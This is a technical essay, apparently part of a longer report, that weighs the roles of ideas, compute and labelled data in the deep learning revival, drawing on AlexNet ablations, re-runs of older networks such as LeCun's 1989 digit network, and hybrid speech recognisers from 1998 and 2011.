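One reading of this history is that pre-training played no part in causing the revival. Convolutional networks had worked without it before 2006, and plain networks worked without it by about 2010. The 2012 network that changed most people's minds was a convolutional network that started from random weights.

Hinton's Nobel lecture gives a different account, in which pre-training mattered because it persuaded people that deep networks could work. His slides compare stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines to an enzyme, because the stacks "helped researchers to make the transition to deep learning" and were not needed afterwards. Hinton said that his laboratory and those of Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun used the stacks between 2006 and 2011. In 2009 two of his students showed that pre-trained networks were better than existing methods at recognising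 fragments of speech. Students from his group then joined leading speech laboratories, and Google put a system based on the method into use in 2012.

There is some support for this besides Hinton's memory, which might favour a method he helped invent. *Deep Learning Comes of Age*, a 2013 news article in Communications of the ACM, quotes LeCun as saying that a "wave of excitement" came from applying unsupervised learning to deep networks. LeCun mentioned another wave around ordinary supervised training of convolutional networks, so pre-training was only part of the attraction even then.

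The papers on the replacements are better evidence, because they show what the researchers were trying to explain. Glorot and Bengio began by asking why the new pre-trained networks did so much better than ordinary ones, and used a pre-trained network as the standard to reach. Martens took both his test tasks and the method he was trying to beat from the work on pre-training. They probably would not have studied these questions in 2010 if everyone had still believed that deep networks were hopeless.

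Comparing pre-training to an enzyme doesn't settle how much it sped up the revival. Without its enzyme, a reaction might take a little longer or practically forever. Without pre-training, the delay would probably have been limited. GPUs and ImageNet did not depend on it, and LeCun's and Schmidhuber's groups had kept working on neural networks through the years when they were unpopular. Someone might well have trained a large convolutional network on ImageNet anyway. But Hinton's group did it first, and we do not know how many more years others would have needed.

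The methods that replaced pre-training were also ideas, although small ones, so its disappearance does not mean that compute and data deserve the credit instead. Starting weights 1.7 times as large require no extra compute, and a ReLU takes less computation than a logistic unit. But faster computers may have helped researchers find these methods. Erhan and colleagues used months of processor time on a cluster, which they said was orders of magnitude more than most earlier work in the area had used, and researchers with slower machines could not have run deep networks hundreds of times to compare starting weights.

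The general idea of learning from unlabelled data first proved useful later in language models, which learn to predict the next piece of text in enormous unlabelled collections before developers adjust them for particular uses. Developers train all the layers of these models together by backpropagation and use no Boltzmann machines. But the models get most of their knowledge from unlabelled data, as Hinton in the 2000s had expected object recognition systems to do.

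## Removing parts of the 2012 ImageNet network one at a time

AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, combined old ideas, new ideas, GPUs and a large labelled dataset. It is named after Alex Krizhevsky, who built it with Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. Researchers can test how much each part mattered with an ablation, an experiment that removes or reverts one part, retrains the rest and measures how much performance drops. The team did this for several parts of AlexNet, and other researchers later did it more thoroughly.

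### The design and the age of its parts

AlexNet has eight layers with weights. The first five are convolutional, starting with 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels, and the last three are fully connected. Nearly all of the 60 million weights are in the fully connected layers, the first of which has about 38 million. No convolutional layer has more than about 1% of the total.

The team trained the network by going through 1.2 million images about 90 times in batches of 128, adjusting the weights more than 800,000 times. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. The network was too large for one card, so the team put half of the filters on each and let the two halves exchange data only at certain layers.

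Much of the 2012 network was old. Backpropagation, convolution and momentum had been in use since the 1980s. So had max pooling, which shrinks a layer's output by keeping only the highest value in each small window. Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016) date it to 1989 in *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*. In 2003, Simard and colleagues had made extra training images by altering existing ones. The main recent parts were the ReLU, which became popular from about 2010, whenever it first appeared, and dropout, which was only a few months old.

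### How dropout works

To reduce overfitting, AlexNet uses dropout in its two fully connected layers of 4,096 units each. Each time a training example passes through the network, the program switches off each unit in these layers with a probability of one half. A unit that is off outputs zero, and its weights get no correction from that example. In testing, all the units are on and the program halves their outputs, so that the next layer receives about the same total as it did in training.

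Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, gave two explanations of why dropout helps. The first is that in an ordinary network, a unit can learn a feature that is useful only because particular other units correct its mistakes, and such features often fail on new images. With dropout, those other units may be missing, so each unit has to learn a feature that is useful in many different combinations. The second is that dropout imitates averaging the predictions of many networks, which is usually better than using one network but takes too long when the networks are large. A network with n units contains 2ⁿ smaller networks, one for each way of switching units off. Dropout trains a different one on almost every example, and they all share the same weights.

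Researchers had added noise to networks before, for instance to the inputs of auto-encoders in 2008. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) extended this to the hidden units and tested it on MNIST digits. The best plain network without dropout or pre-training had a 1.60% error rate. Dropout, in a somewhat larger network, reduced this to 1.35%. Adding ReLUs reduced it to 1.25%, and then capping the size of the weights reduced it to 1.06%. A network with more than 65 million weights reached 0.95%, although it was trained on only 60,000 labelled digits.

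The gain on ImageNet was larger. In July 2012, Hinton and colleagues reported results for a forerunner of AlexNet that ran on a single GTX 580. It misclassified 48.6% of the test images without dropout and 42.4% with it. Only the version with dropout beat the best published error rate at the time, 45.7%. However, the version without dropout also lacked the two large fully connected layers, because those layers made the results worse unless dropout was used. The 6.2-point gain therefore measures the combined benefit of dropout and the extra layers it made usable.

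### What the team's own ablations found

The ImageNet contest measured top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's first choice is wrong, and top-5 error, the share for which the correct category is not among its first five choices. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports the following losses in accuracy.

| Change to AlexNet | Rise in top-1 error | Rise in top-5 error |
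|---|---|---|
| One GPU, with half as many filters in most convolutional layers | 1.7 points | 1.2 points |
| No response normalisation | 1.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Pooling windows that do not overlap | 0.4 points | 0.3 points |
| No random colour changes in the training images | over 1 point | not given |
| One middle convolutional layer removed | about 2 points | not given |

Response normalisation reduces a unit's output when neighbouring filters respond strongly at the same place in the image. The first row understates the benefit of a larger network because the one-GPU version was more than half the size of AlexNet. Its fully connected layers and last convolutional layer were still full size.

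None of these changes accounts for AlexNet's lead. On the images from the 2010 contest, which the team used for most of its experiments, the network had a top-1 error of 37.5%, 8.2 points below the best earlier result. Even if the first four losses could simply be added, they would total about 4.5 points, and the first of them came from making the network smaller.

Combining networks also improved the winning score in 2012. A single AlexNet had a top-5 error of 18.2%, and averaging the predictions of five such networks reduced it to 16.4%. The team reached 15.3% by adding two networks that had an extra layer and were first trained on all 15 million ImageNet images. But even the single network's error was 8 percentage points lower than that of the runner-up, which averaged several classifiers.

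The table leaves out the parts that probably mattered most. Besides changing colours, the team trained on random crops of each image and their mirror images. The paper reports "substantial overfitting" without the crops and mirror images, and without dropout, but gives no error rate for either case or for an AlexNet without ReLUs. In slides for the contest, also titled *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the team described tanh units as "very bad (slow to train)".

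### Ideas that act like more compute

The evidence for that remark came from a smaller experiment. The team trained two four-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one with ReLUs and one with tanh units, and chose the best learning rate for each. The ReLU network reached 25% training error six times faster.

If the same factor applied to AlexNet, a tanh version would have needed about five weeks on the same two GPUs. A single run of that length was feasible. For *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) trained each network for two to three weeks on four GPUs, about as many GPU-days, although their GPUs were newer. But trying many designs at five weeks each would have been much harder, which fits the AlexNet team's remark that it could not have experimented with networks this large without ReLUs.

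In this test, then, the ReLU had the same effect as a computer six times as fast. An idea's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach a given performance. Ideas of this kind make it harder to separate the two explanations of the revival. One can credit compute, because neural networks had been short of it, or ideas, because the ReLU made up the shortage by getting more out of each operation.

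Dropout required more compute because it roughly doubled the number of training steps, but it allowed a larger network to learn from the same labelled data. Random crops and mirror images enlarged the training set by a factor of 2,048, though the copies of each image were very similar. Preparing them added almost no time because the CPU did it while the GPUs trained on the previous batch.

Some ideas do more than save resources. *Batch Normalization* (2015) introduced a method that rescales the input to each unit so that it has an average of zero and a variance of one across a small batch of examples. This allows larger training steps without the weights growing out of control. Together with a higher learning rate and several other changes, the method let a network called Inception reach its previous accuracy in 14 times fewer steps, which is again a compute-equivalent gain. But a version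 of Inception with logistic units did no better than guessing among the 1,000 categories until the researchers added batch normalization, which raised its accuracy to 69.8%, close to the original ReLU version's 72.2%. A faster computer may not help a network that learns nothing at all, so here the idea probably did something that extra compute could not have done.

### A broader set of ablations

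Mishkin and colleagues tested far more changes than the original team. They used CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet, with smaller images and smaller fully connected layers so that one training run took 24 hours on a single GPU. The table shows some of their results, each from a single change.

| Change | Top-1 accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| Tanh instead of ReLU | 40.1% | −7.0 points |
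| No activation function | 38.9% | −8.2 points |
| Half the width | 41.6% | −5.5 points |
| Twice the width | 53.3% | +6.2 points |
| 600,000 training images instead of 1.2 million | 42.5% | −4.6 points |
| 400,000 training images | 39.3% | −7.8 points |
| 200,000 training images | 30.5% | −16.6 points |
| Wrong labels on 32% of the images | 40.1% | −7.0 points |

Width here means the number of filters or units in each layer. The network without an activation function still had max pooling, which is non-linear, and this may be why it did nearly as well as the tanh network. With logistic units, the error never began to fall.

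These figures let us compare the effects of an idea, the network's size and the amount of labelled data. Replacing ReLUs with tanh units hurt performance about as much as removing 60% of the training images or making the network slightly less than half as wide. By this measure the ReLU was important, but no more so than a moderate change in data or network size. The smallest training set in the table caused by far the largest drop in performance, even though it was several times as large as typical collections of labelled images before ImageNet.

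The comparison is limited because Mishkin and colleagues trained a smaller ReLU network but not a wider tanh network, so we don't know whether doubling the tanh network's width would have made up the 7 points. The tanh network also trained for the same number of steps as the others, and if it learned more slowly, a longer run might have closed some of the gap. However, it benefited from dropout and a recent method for scaling the starting weights, which networks of the 1990s didn't have.

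### Parts that later networks did without

Several of AlexNet's unusual features soon disappeared. Simonyan and Zisserman trained an 11-layer network with and without response normalisation and got top-1 errors of 29.7% and 29.6%. They left normalisation out of their deeper networks, which they described as the classical convolutional design of 1989 with many more layers. They also used pooling windows that did not overlap. Mishkin and colleagues found that such windows did 1.3 points better than overlapping ones, though mainly because theirs left the next layer with a larger grid of values. The AlexNet team had compared grids of equal size.

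The network was split between two GPUs because the GTX 580 had little memory. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) fully connected the two halves and trained the network on a single GTX 580 in about 12 days. They also used smaller filters in the first layer and sampled the image more finely, which lowered the top-5 error by 1.7 points. This was larger than any top-5 improvement the original team reported for a single feature.

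Dropout lasted longer, but other methods later took over its role of reducing overfitting. *Network In Network* (2013) replaced the large fully connected layers, where most overfitting occurred, with an average that has no weights to train. Batch normalisation also reduces overfitting, because the other images in a batch slightly alter how the network processes each one. *ImageNet pre-trained models with batch normalization* (2016) describes a version of AlexNet that uses batch normalisation in place of dropout and response normalisation. The much deeper networks in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) also used batch normalisation without dropout.

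Those networks kept AlexNet's random crops, mirror images and colour changes. *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification* (2022) reports that no competitive vision model is known to leave out such alterations of the training images. However, Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues (2014) found in *Return of the Devil in the Details* that they helped older methods about as much as they helped neural networks.

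Simonyan and Zisserman removed response normalisation without replacing it, so their network did not need it. Later networks replaced dropout with ideas that were not available in 2012, so its disappearance does not show that AlexNet could have won without it.

### Why the losses do not add up

Removing parts of a network one at a time can make each look unnecessary if the others can compensate for its loss. Zeiler and Fergus rebuilt the original AlexNet, matched its error rate to within 0.1 percentage points, and removed layers, retraining the network from scratch each time.

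| Layers removed | Top-1 error |
|---|---|
| None | 40.5% |
| Two middle convolutional layers | 45.4% |
| Both large fully connected layers | 44.8% |
| All four | 71.3% |

The two separate removals raised the error rate by 4.9 and 4.3 points, or 9.2 in total, but removing all four layers together raised it by 30.8. Someone who saw only the separate results would badly underestimate how much the network depended on having enough layers. The third row also reflects two changes, because removing the fully connected layers removed all the dropout too.

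The contributions of different parts can also overlap. Mishkin and colleagues combined several recent improvements and found that CaffeNet gained slightly less than the sum of their separate gains. The same combination made GoogLeNet, a more elaborate network, 1.3 points worse. How much an idea helps one network therefore doesn't reliably predict how much it will help another, particularly one from a different decade.

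Developers also tune a system with all its parts in place. Hinton and colleagues chose their network designs by how well they performed with dropout, which may have put the versions without it at a disadvantage. If dropout had not existed, Krizhevsky might have chosen smaller fully connected layers or looked for another remedy, which other researchers found within three years. An ablation removes a part from a finished system, so it probably overstates how much worse researchers would have done if they had never had that part.

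All these experiments also used ImageNet and modern GPUs, and most removed only one recent idea. They do not measure how well a network with only the ideas of 1990 would have done with the same data and hardware.

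## Old networks re-run with modern hardware, data and training methods

In a re-run, researchers retrain an old network with newer hardware, more data or better training methods. Re-runs come closer than ablations, which start from a modern network, to the untested combination of old ideas with the compute and labelled data of 2012.

### Large plain networks on digits

By 2010, the best results on MNIST digits came from convolutional networks, some with pre-training. Plain networks with many layers had seemed no better than shallow ones. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether this was a real limit or whether the deep networks just needed more training time. Testing this on an ordinary processor would have taken weeks or months.

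A group that included Schmidhuber trained multilayer perceptrons with tanh units by ordinary backpropagation from random weights, without convolution, pre-training or momentum. A graphics card ran the training calculations 40 times as fast as a CPU.

| Units in each hidden layer | Weights | Test error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 500 | 1.34 million | 0.49% | 23.4 hours |
| 1,500, 1,000 and 500 | 3.26 million | 0.46% | 44.2 hours |
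| 2,000, 1,500, 1,000 and 500 | 6.69 million | 0.41% | 66.7 hours |
| 2,500, 2,000, 1,500, 1,000 and 500 | 12.11 million | 0.35% | 114.5 hours |
| Nine layers of 1,000 | 8.86 million | 0.44% | 107.7 hours |

The previous record error rates were 0.40%, from the convolutional network of Simard and colleagues, and 0.39%, from a convolutional network with pre-training. The best plain network misclassified only four fewer digits in 10,000 than the second of these. That difference is too small to show that it was better, but it had at least matched the specialised methods. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", though they expected the most successful future methods to combine the two.

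Without the graphics card, the largest network would have taken about six months to train. The group estimated that processors were at least 20 times slower in the 1990s, when researchers first tested plain networks on MNIST. At that speed, training it on a single processor would have taken more than ten years.

The experiment also relied on the idea of varying the training images. Before every pass through the training set, the program rotated, stretched and warped all 60,000 digits afresh, so the network rarely saw the same image twice. It did this partly with a method that Simard and colleagues had introduced in 2003. In a follow-up report, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues wrote that the deformations "proved essential" to prevent overfitting.

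The follow-up allows a rough comparison of how much the deformations and the network's size each reduced the error. Seven small networks, each with one hidden layer of 800 units, had an average error of 1.80% when trained on the original digits. Seven identical networks trained on deformed digits averaged 0.69%, lower by a factor of 2.6. The network with 12 million weights, about 18 times as many as each small one, reduced the error by a further factor of two. The large network needed the deformations to avoid overfitting. Producing them required fast hardware, and the group had to move part of the warping to the graphics card to keep up with the training.

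The starting weights may have helped too. The group drew them uniformly between −0.05 and 0.05, which gives a variance of about 0.00083. In a layer with 1,000 inputs, n · Var(W) is then 0.83, and the slope of the group's scaled tanh function raises that to about 1.1. This is close to the value of 1 that Glorot and Bengio recommended in the same year, whereas the usual rule of thumb would have given less than 0.5. The network with nine hidden layers may therefore have managed without pre-training partly because its starting weights were about the right size, which required no extra compute.

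### The 1989 digit network, retrained in 2022

In 2022 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a convolutional network that Yann LeCun's group had described in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989). The network had 9,760 weights and originally took three days to train on a Sun workstation. Karpathy's laptop trained it in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times as fast, without using its graphics hardware. A data-centre GPU was slower than the laptop, probably because the network was so small and learned from one image at a time, which left little work to run in parallel.

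Karpathy re-ran the network with methods close to those of 1989, and it misread 4.09% of 2,007 test digits, compared with the 5.0% reported in the original paper. An independent re-run, described on the web page *LeCun 1989 CNN*, got 4.19%. Karpathy then added modern methods one after another, without enlarging the network or its training set of 7,291 digits.

| Methods, each added to those above | Passes through the training set | Test error |
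|---|---|---|
| Close to those of 1989 | 23 | 4.09% |
| Cross-entropy, with no tanh function on the outputs | 23 | 4.38% |
| AdamW | 23 | 3.59% |
| Random shifts of the images by up to one pixel | 60 | 2.19% |
| Dropout and ReLUs | 80 | 1.59% |

The 1989 network measured error as the squared distance from a target value. Cross-entropy instead measures error from the probability that the network gives to the correct category. Switching to cross-entropy let the network fit every training digit but made it slightly worse on new ones, a clear sign of overfitting. The training algorithm AdamW adjusts the step size separately for each weight. It also slightly penalizes large weights, so some of its benefit may have come from less overfitting.

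Shifting the images helped most, accounting for 1.4 of the 2.5 percentage points of improvement. Replacing tanh units with ReLUs in the original network made little difference, although ReLUs had greatly shortened AlexNet's training. The 1989 network had only four layers with weights, so the training signal had fewer layers in which to fade. Karpathy attributed most of the improvement in the last step to dropout.

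Karpathy also tried a larger training set of 50,000 digits, first with the old methods and then with the new ones.

| | 7,291 training digits | 50,000 training digits |
|---|---|---|
| **Methods of about 1989** | 4.09% | 2.74% |
| **Modern methods** | 1.59% | 1.25% |

On this task, the modern methods had a lower error with the old data than the old methods had with seven times as much. They divided the error by 2.6 on the small training set and by 2.2 on the large one. The extra data divided it by 1.5 with the old methods and by 1.3 with the new ones. If we count in factors, as with the invented numbers in the first section, the methods account for 80% of the improvement when they are added before the extra data and 66% when they are added after it.

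However, much of this credit depends on counting the shifted images as a method rather than as extra data. The shifts alone divided the error by about 1.6, and all the other modern methods together divided it by about the same amount. A digit that can move by one pixel in any direction has nine possible positions, so shifting turns 7,291 digits into at most about 65,600 different images. The shifts reduced the error by 39%, while training on 50,000 real digits reduced the old network's error by 33%. In effect, shifting supplied about as much useful data as a seven-fold increase in labelled examples.

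The runs also used different amounts of compute. Karpathy estimated that the modern methods would have lengthened training in 1989 from three days to almost 12, which would still have been practical for a laboratory. In the run with the old methods and 50,000 digits, the network went through the digits 100 times, so it processed 30 times as many images as in the original run. This would have taken about three months on the 1989 workstation. The result for more data therefore also reflects more compute. Extra passes through the original 7,291 digits did not help much, so more compute alone would not have improved the old network much at this size.

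Karpathy kept the network's size fixed at 9,760 weights, so the experiment could not measure how much compute helps by making larger networks possible. He expected that any large further gain would need a bigger network. A network this small would also show almost no benefit from normalisation and residual connections, which let a signal bypass a layer. Karpathy pointed out that these ideas matter mostly in much larger networks.

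The error rates are hard to compare with the 1989 result because Karpathy used shrunken MNIST digits, believing that the original data had been lost. But a set with the same numbers of training and test digits seems to have survived. Stanford offers it for download, credits it to the AT&T group and describes an error rate of 2.5% on its test digits as excellent. In *Human Performance on the USPS Database*, Chaaban and Scheessele (2007) asked four students to read these test digits. The students' error rate was 2.57%, or 2.37% without four mislabeled digits.

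Karpathy's best networks had error rates of 1.59% and 1.25%, lower than people's on the original test, which suggests that his digits were easier. Le Cun and colleagues also reported that about half of their smaller network's mistakes on test digits came from faulty separation of neighbouring digits, and better training could not have removed many of those. Karpathy's figures compare the methods fairly on his own digits, but the same methods would probably have improved results less on the real postal codes.

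Even so, this is some of the most direct evidence about what new ideas could have done with old resources. LeCun's group could have run all these methods in 1989 if it had known about them, and they would probably have removed a substantial share of the network's avoidable errors. It is less likely that this would have brought about the revival, since most researchers abandoned neural networks even though digit-reading networks already worked well enough to process cheques.

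### Re-runs on photographs

Photographs are a harder test of the claim that plain networks only needed scale. In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) trained multilayer perceptrons on photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Without extra data, their best network classified 31.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly. ResNet-18, a small convolutional network designed in 2015, reached 69.7%, though it had the advantage of full-resolution images.

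Bachmann and colleagues then trained their networks on about 12 million labelled photographs before adjusting them for each task. Accuracy on the small CIFAR-10 photographs rose to 94.2%, slightly above the 93.2% of a ResNet-18 that had seen only CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it rose to 43.3%, and to 51.5% when the network averaged its predictions over 100 random crops of each test photograph. AlexNet had reached nearly 60% in 2012 with a tenth as many training images. More data can make up for the lack of convolution, but ten times as much was not enough on ImageNet.

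Altering the training images improved accuracy here, as it had with digits. One of the smaller networks reached 38.7% on ImageNet when its 12 million training images were randomly flipped, cropped and blended, and 15.2% when they were not. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that a plain network learns from these alterations facts about images that are built into convolutional networks, for example that moving an object doesn't change what it is.

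They also measured how the test error E falls as compute C grows, and fitted the curve

E(C) = a(b + C)^(−α) + E∞

where a and b are constants and E∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. The exponent α was between 0.12 and 0.35, depending on the task. Once C is large, ten times the compute therefore removes between about a quarter and a little over half of the avoidable error.

Plain networks also differed from other designs in how best to use additional compute. The ideal number of training images grew as C^0.65 and the ideal number of weights as C^0.35, where C is the amount of compute. With 100 times the compute, the best choice was therefore about 20 times as many images but only five times as many weights. Earlier research on language transformers had recommended increasing both by about ten times. A plain network thus needs unusually large amounts of data, which supports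 the view that convolution is mainly a way to save data.

All of this ran on a single GPU, and the largest network took about 100 hours to make 800 passes through the 12 million images. But unlike the plain networks of the 1980s, these had ReLUs, residual connections, layer normalisation and a training algorithm published in 2023. Layer normalisation rescales the signals within each layer, and Bachmann and colleagues found that even their simplest design needed it to train reliably at every size.

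Other researchers have left a network's design alone and changed only its training. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) did this with ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network from 2015. The network's accuracy on ImageNet was originally 75.3%, and it rose to 80.4% with a new training recipe and the same labelled data. The recipe uses 600 passes through the data instead of 90. Among other changes, it blends pairs of photographs and trains the network to identify the objects in both. Training took 4.6 days on four GPUs.

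A shorter version of the recipe, with 100 passes over the training data and smaller training images, still reached 78.1% with a little under 60% of the original procedure's arithmetic. New training methods thus added 2.8 percentage points while using less compute. The full recipe took about seven times as long as the shorter one and added another 2.3 points, which gives some idea of how much of the improvement came from longer training. Longer training would probably have helped less with the old methods, because the full recipe includes additional measures against overfitting.

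In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) tested whether convolution had become outdated. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn which patches should exchange information, had replaced convolutional networks at the top of many rankings, and many researchers believed they made better use of very large datasets. Smith and colleagues trained NFNet, a convolutional design published in 2021, on about 4 billion labelled images, using up to 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips.

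The best NFNet reached 90.4% on ImageNet, compared with 86.8% for the same family of networks without extra data. Three vision transformers had reached between 90.2% and 90.45%, and Smith and colleagues estimated that training them on the same chips would take between 120,000 and 280,000 core-hours. Plotted against compute on logarithmic scales, the error on held-out images fell along a straight line, as it does for language models.

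Smith and colleagues concluded that compute and data matter most for the performance of "a sensibly designed model", which they defined in a footnote as one that is expressive enough and in which gradients propagate stably. Many of the deep networks researchers tried in the 1990s and 2000s would fail the second condition. The result is therefore good evidence that two modern designs perform about equally well, but it does not show that an old network would have worked at that scale.

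None of these experiments trained a network on ImageNet with only the methods of 1990, and neither did Mishkin and colleagues with their tanh version of AlexNet. A better test would use a large convolutional network with tanh units, starting weights typical of 1990 and no dropout, and train it until it stopped improving.

### The effect of modern tuning

Re-runs also benefit from what researchers have since learned about tuning, such as how to choose the starting weights, the size of the training steps, the number of passes through the data and the strength of the measures against overfitting. These choices rarely appear in descriptions of a network's design, but they can change its performance as much as a new design would.

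Even Karpathy's copy of the 1989 methods used some modern knowledge. The formula for the starting weights seemed to be missing a square-root sign in the surviving file of the paper, so Karpathy restored the sign to keep the signal at a steady size. He also replaced the original algorithm, an approximate form of Newton's method, with simple gradient descent, and had to guess some of the connections between layers. Someone without his experience might have guessed wrongly and blamed the network for the poor results.

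Wightman and colleagues showed that tuning can easily reverse a comparison between networks. They developed one training recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, and trained each network with both. All four runs used the same number of passes over the training data.

| | Recipe tuned for ResNet-50 | Recipe tuned for DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-50** | 79.9% | 79.2% |
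| **DeiT-S** | 79.6% | 80.4% |

Each network outperformed the other when trained with its own recipe, so using the same training recipe for both does not guarantee a fair comparison. Comparing a new network with an old one's published score is worse, because the old one may have had a much weaker recipe. Smith and colleagues complained that many papers on vision transformers compared them with weak convolutional networks. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) tried to separate the effects of network design and training by modernising a ResNet step by step until it resembled a transformer in everything except its use of convolution.

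A recent example is layerwise learning rates, which give different layers training steps of different sizes. *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (Vysyaraju, Duvvuri and colleagues, 2026) tested a published version of the idea on six network designs. It did better than equal steps in two of them. With a basic step size ten times as large, it did better in five. The earlier step size had been too small for most of the networks, and reducing it further in some layers worsened the results. When the researchers compared a range of layerwise schemes with well-tuned networks over longer training, the average effect was negligible in two of the three designs tested.

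Tuning can bias the evidence in either direction. If researchers run an old network with modern compute and modern settings and it succeeds, they may credit compute with an improvement that came from the settings. If they keep the old settings, they may underestimate the old design, because its inventors would have adjusted those settings for a larger machine. Studies that re-tuned older recurrent networks for language face the same problem.

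Knowledge about tuning is hard to classify as an idea or as compute, because researchers acquire most of it by trial and error, which requires compute. At three days per run, a 1989 workstation could train LeCun's network about 120 times in a year, while Karpathy's laptop could complete as many runs in three hours. Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with 100 different random seeds to find out how much luck affected the score, which would have taken a single GPU about two and a half years.

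The improvement in an early re-run by Simard and colleagues had the same mixture of causes. In 2003 their plain network misread 1.1% of MNIST digits after training on images with simple distortions, while a similar network from the 1990s had misread 1.6%. They suggested that faster hardware and cross-entropy, which trained faster than squared error, had also helped. They left out momentum, penalties on large weights and several other common techniques after finding that these did not help.

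A re-run gives an old network modern settings that took many experiments to find. A researcher in 1990 with a modern GPU could probably have found many of these settings in several years, but with only one week would have had to rely on the settings of 1990. The success of a re-run is therefore better evidence of what several years with the GPU would have achieved than of what one week would have.

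## Speech recognition: the same method in the 1990s and the 2010s

The results of re-running an old network depend on how present-day researchers set it up. Speech recognition allows a comparison that avoids this problem, because researchers built the same kind of system, the hybrid recogniser, in both the 1990s and the 2010s and tuned it with what they knew at the time. It performed worse than its main rival in 1998 but better by 2012.

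### How a hybrid recogniser works

A speech recogniser cuts a recording into short overlapping slices, typically about 25 milliseconds long, to work out which words were spoken. For decades most systems did this with a hidden Markov model, which treats each word as a chain of states, with one or more states for each speech sound. An acoustic model scores how well each state fits each slice. The recogniser then searches for the word sequence with the best combined score from the acoustic model and a language model, which estimates how likely words are to follow one another.

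The standard acoustic model was a Gaussian mixture, which describes the typical sound of each state as a sum of bell-shaped curves. It estimates P(x | q), the probability of hearing slice x in state q. In a hybrid recogniser, a neural network takes its place. Bourlard and Morgan, in *A Continuous Speech Recognition System Embedding MLP into HMM*, described an early version at the end of the 1980s, using a multilayer perceptron that also received the neighbouring slices. A network trained to classify slices estimates the reverse probability, P(q | x), so the hybrid converts it with Bayes' rule:

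P(x | q) / P(x) = P(q | x) / P(q)

Here P(q) is how often the state occurs in the training data. P(x) is the same for every state, so it doesn't affect which state fits best.

The network needs a label for each slice, but researchers usually have only a transcript of the words. So they use an existing recogniser to assign each slice to a state. Once they have a better network, they can use it to repeat this step and get better labels.

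### Larger networks for broadcast news in 1998

Some researchers doubted that hybrid recognisers could make good use of large training sets. Robinson, Cook and colleagues tested this in *Connectionist Speech Recognition of Broadcast News* (2000). They trained multilayer perceptrons with hidden layers of 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 units, using 9.25, 18.5, 37 and 74 hours of news programmes for each size. The error fell substantially over the whole range when the network and the training set grew together.

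*Size matters* (Ellis and Morgan, 1999), part of the same line of work, used very simple networks with one hidden layer, a window of nine slices and an output for each of 54 sound categories. When training time was limited, the best results came from about 25 training slices per weight. The largest network tested had about 700,000 weights, so the 16 million slices in 74 hours of speech gave it about 23 per weight.

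The group then doubled the size again. *Some aspects of the ICSI 1998 Broadcast News effort* (Ellis, 1998) gives results for networks that used a different representation of the sound. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

| Hidden units | Training speech | Training time | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37 hours | 4 days | 38.6% |
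| 4,000 | 74 hours | 7 days | 35.3% |
| 8,000 | 142 hours | 21 days | 31.6% |

The largest network had about 2.5 million weights, and training it on special-purpose hardware took some 10¹⁵ weight updates.

Ellis and Morgan reported diminishing returns for the largest systems, although in the table the second doubling helps at least as much as the first. Better labels may explain the difference, because the 8,000-unit network used labels from two further rounds of relabelling. Ellis's slides from December 1998, *Broadcast News*, show that an earlier round had lowered the error from 39.4% to 38.6% with no change in the network's size or the amount of speech.

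For the official 1998 evaluation, the group combined this network with several recurrent networks, whose size was limited by the hardware's memory. The combined system came seventh of nine, with error rates of 21.7% and 20.0% on the two test sets. The best systems, which used Gaussian mixtures, reached 13.8% and 12.4%. The acoustic model may not account for the whole gap, since Ellis noted that groups working on broadcast news had concentrated on adapting their systems to different speakers.

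### What had changed by 2011

In *Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription* (2011), Seide, Li and colleagues trained a hybrid recogniser on telephone conversations. Its network still had logistic units and learned by backpropagation with momentum, as in the 1986 paper, but differed from the 1998 network in several ways.

| | 1998 network | 2011 network |
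|---|---|---|
| Training speech | 142 hours | 309 hours |
| Hidden layers | 1, with 8,000 units | 7, with 2,048 units each |
| Output categories | 54 | 9,304 |
| Weights | 2.5 million | 45 million |
| Hardware | Special-purpose | One or two GPUs |
| Training time | 21 days | About 30 days |

The 2011 network went through its training speech about 20 times. If its slices were 10 milliseconds apart, as is usual, multiplying weights, slices and passes gives about 10¹⁷, a hundred times the 1998 figure. Training on GPUs took only about one and a half times as many days as in 1998. The network had only two or three training slices per weight, far fewer than the 25 that worked best in 1999, when training time was the main constraint.

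The large number of output categories came from the Gaussian mixture systems. A "t" sounds different in "stop" and "tree", so those systems had separate states for a sound depending on the sounds around it, and grouped similar states to keep the number manageable. Hybrid recognisers of the 1990s mostly had one state for each sound. Robinson and colleagues found that their networks worked best with few states, and other groups tried to account for neighbouring sounds by dividing the task among several networks. According to Seide and colleagues, researchers long assumed that a single network could not handle thousands of states, until Yu, Deng and Dahl showed in 2010 that context-dependent states worked very well.

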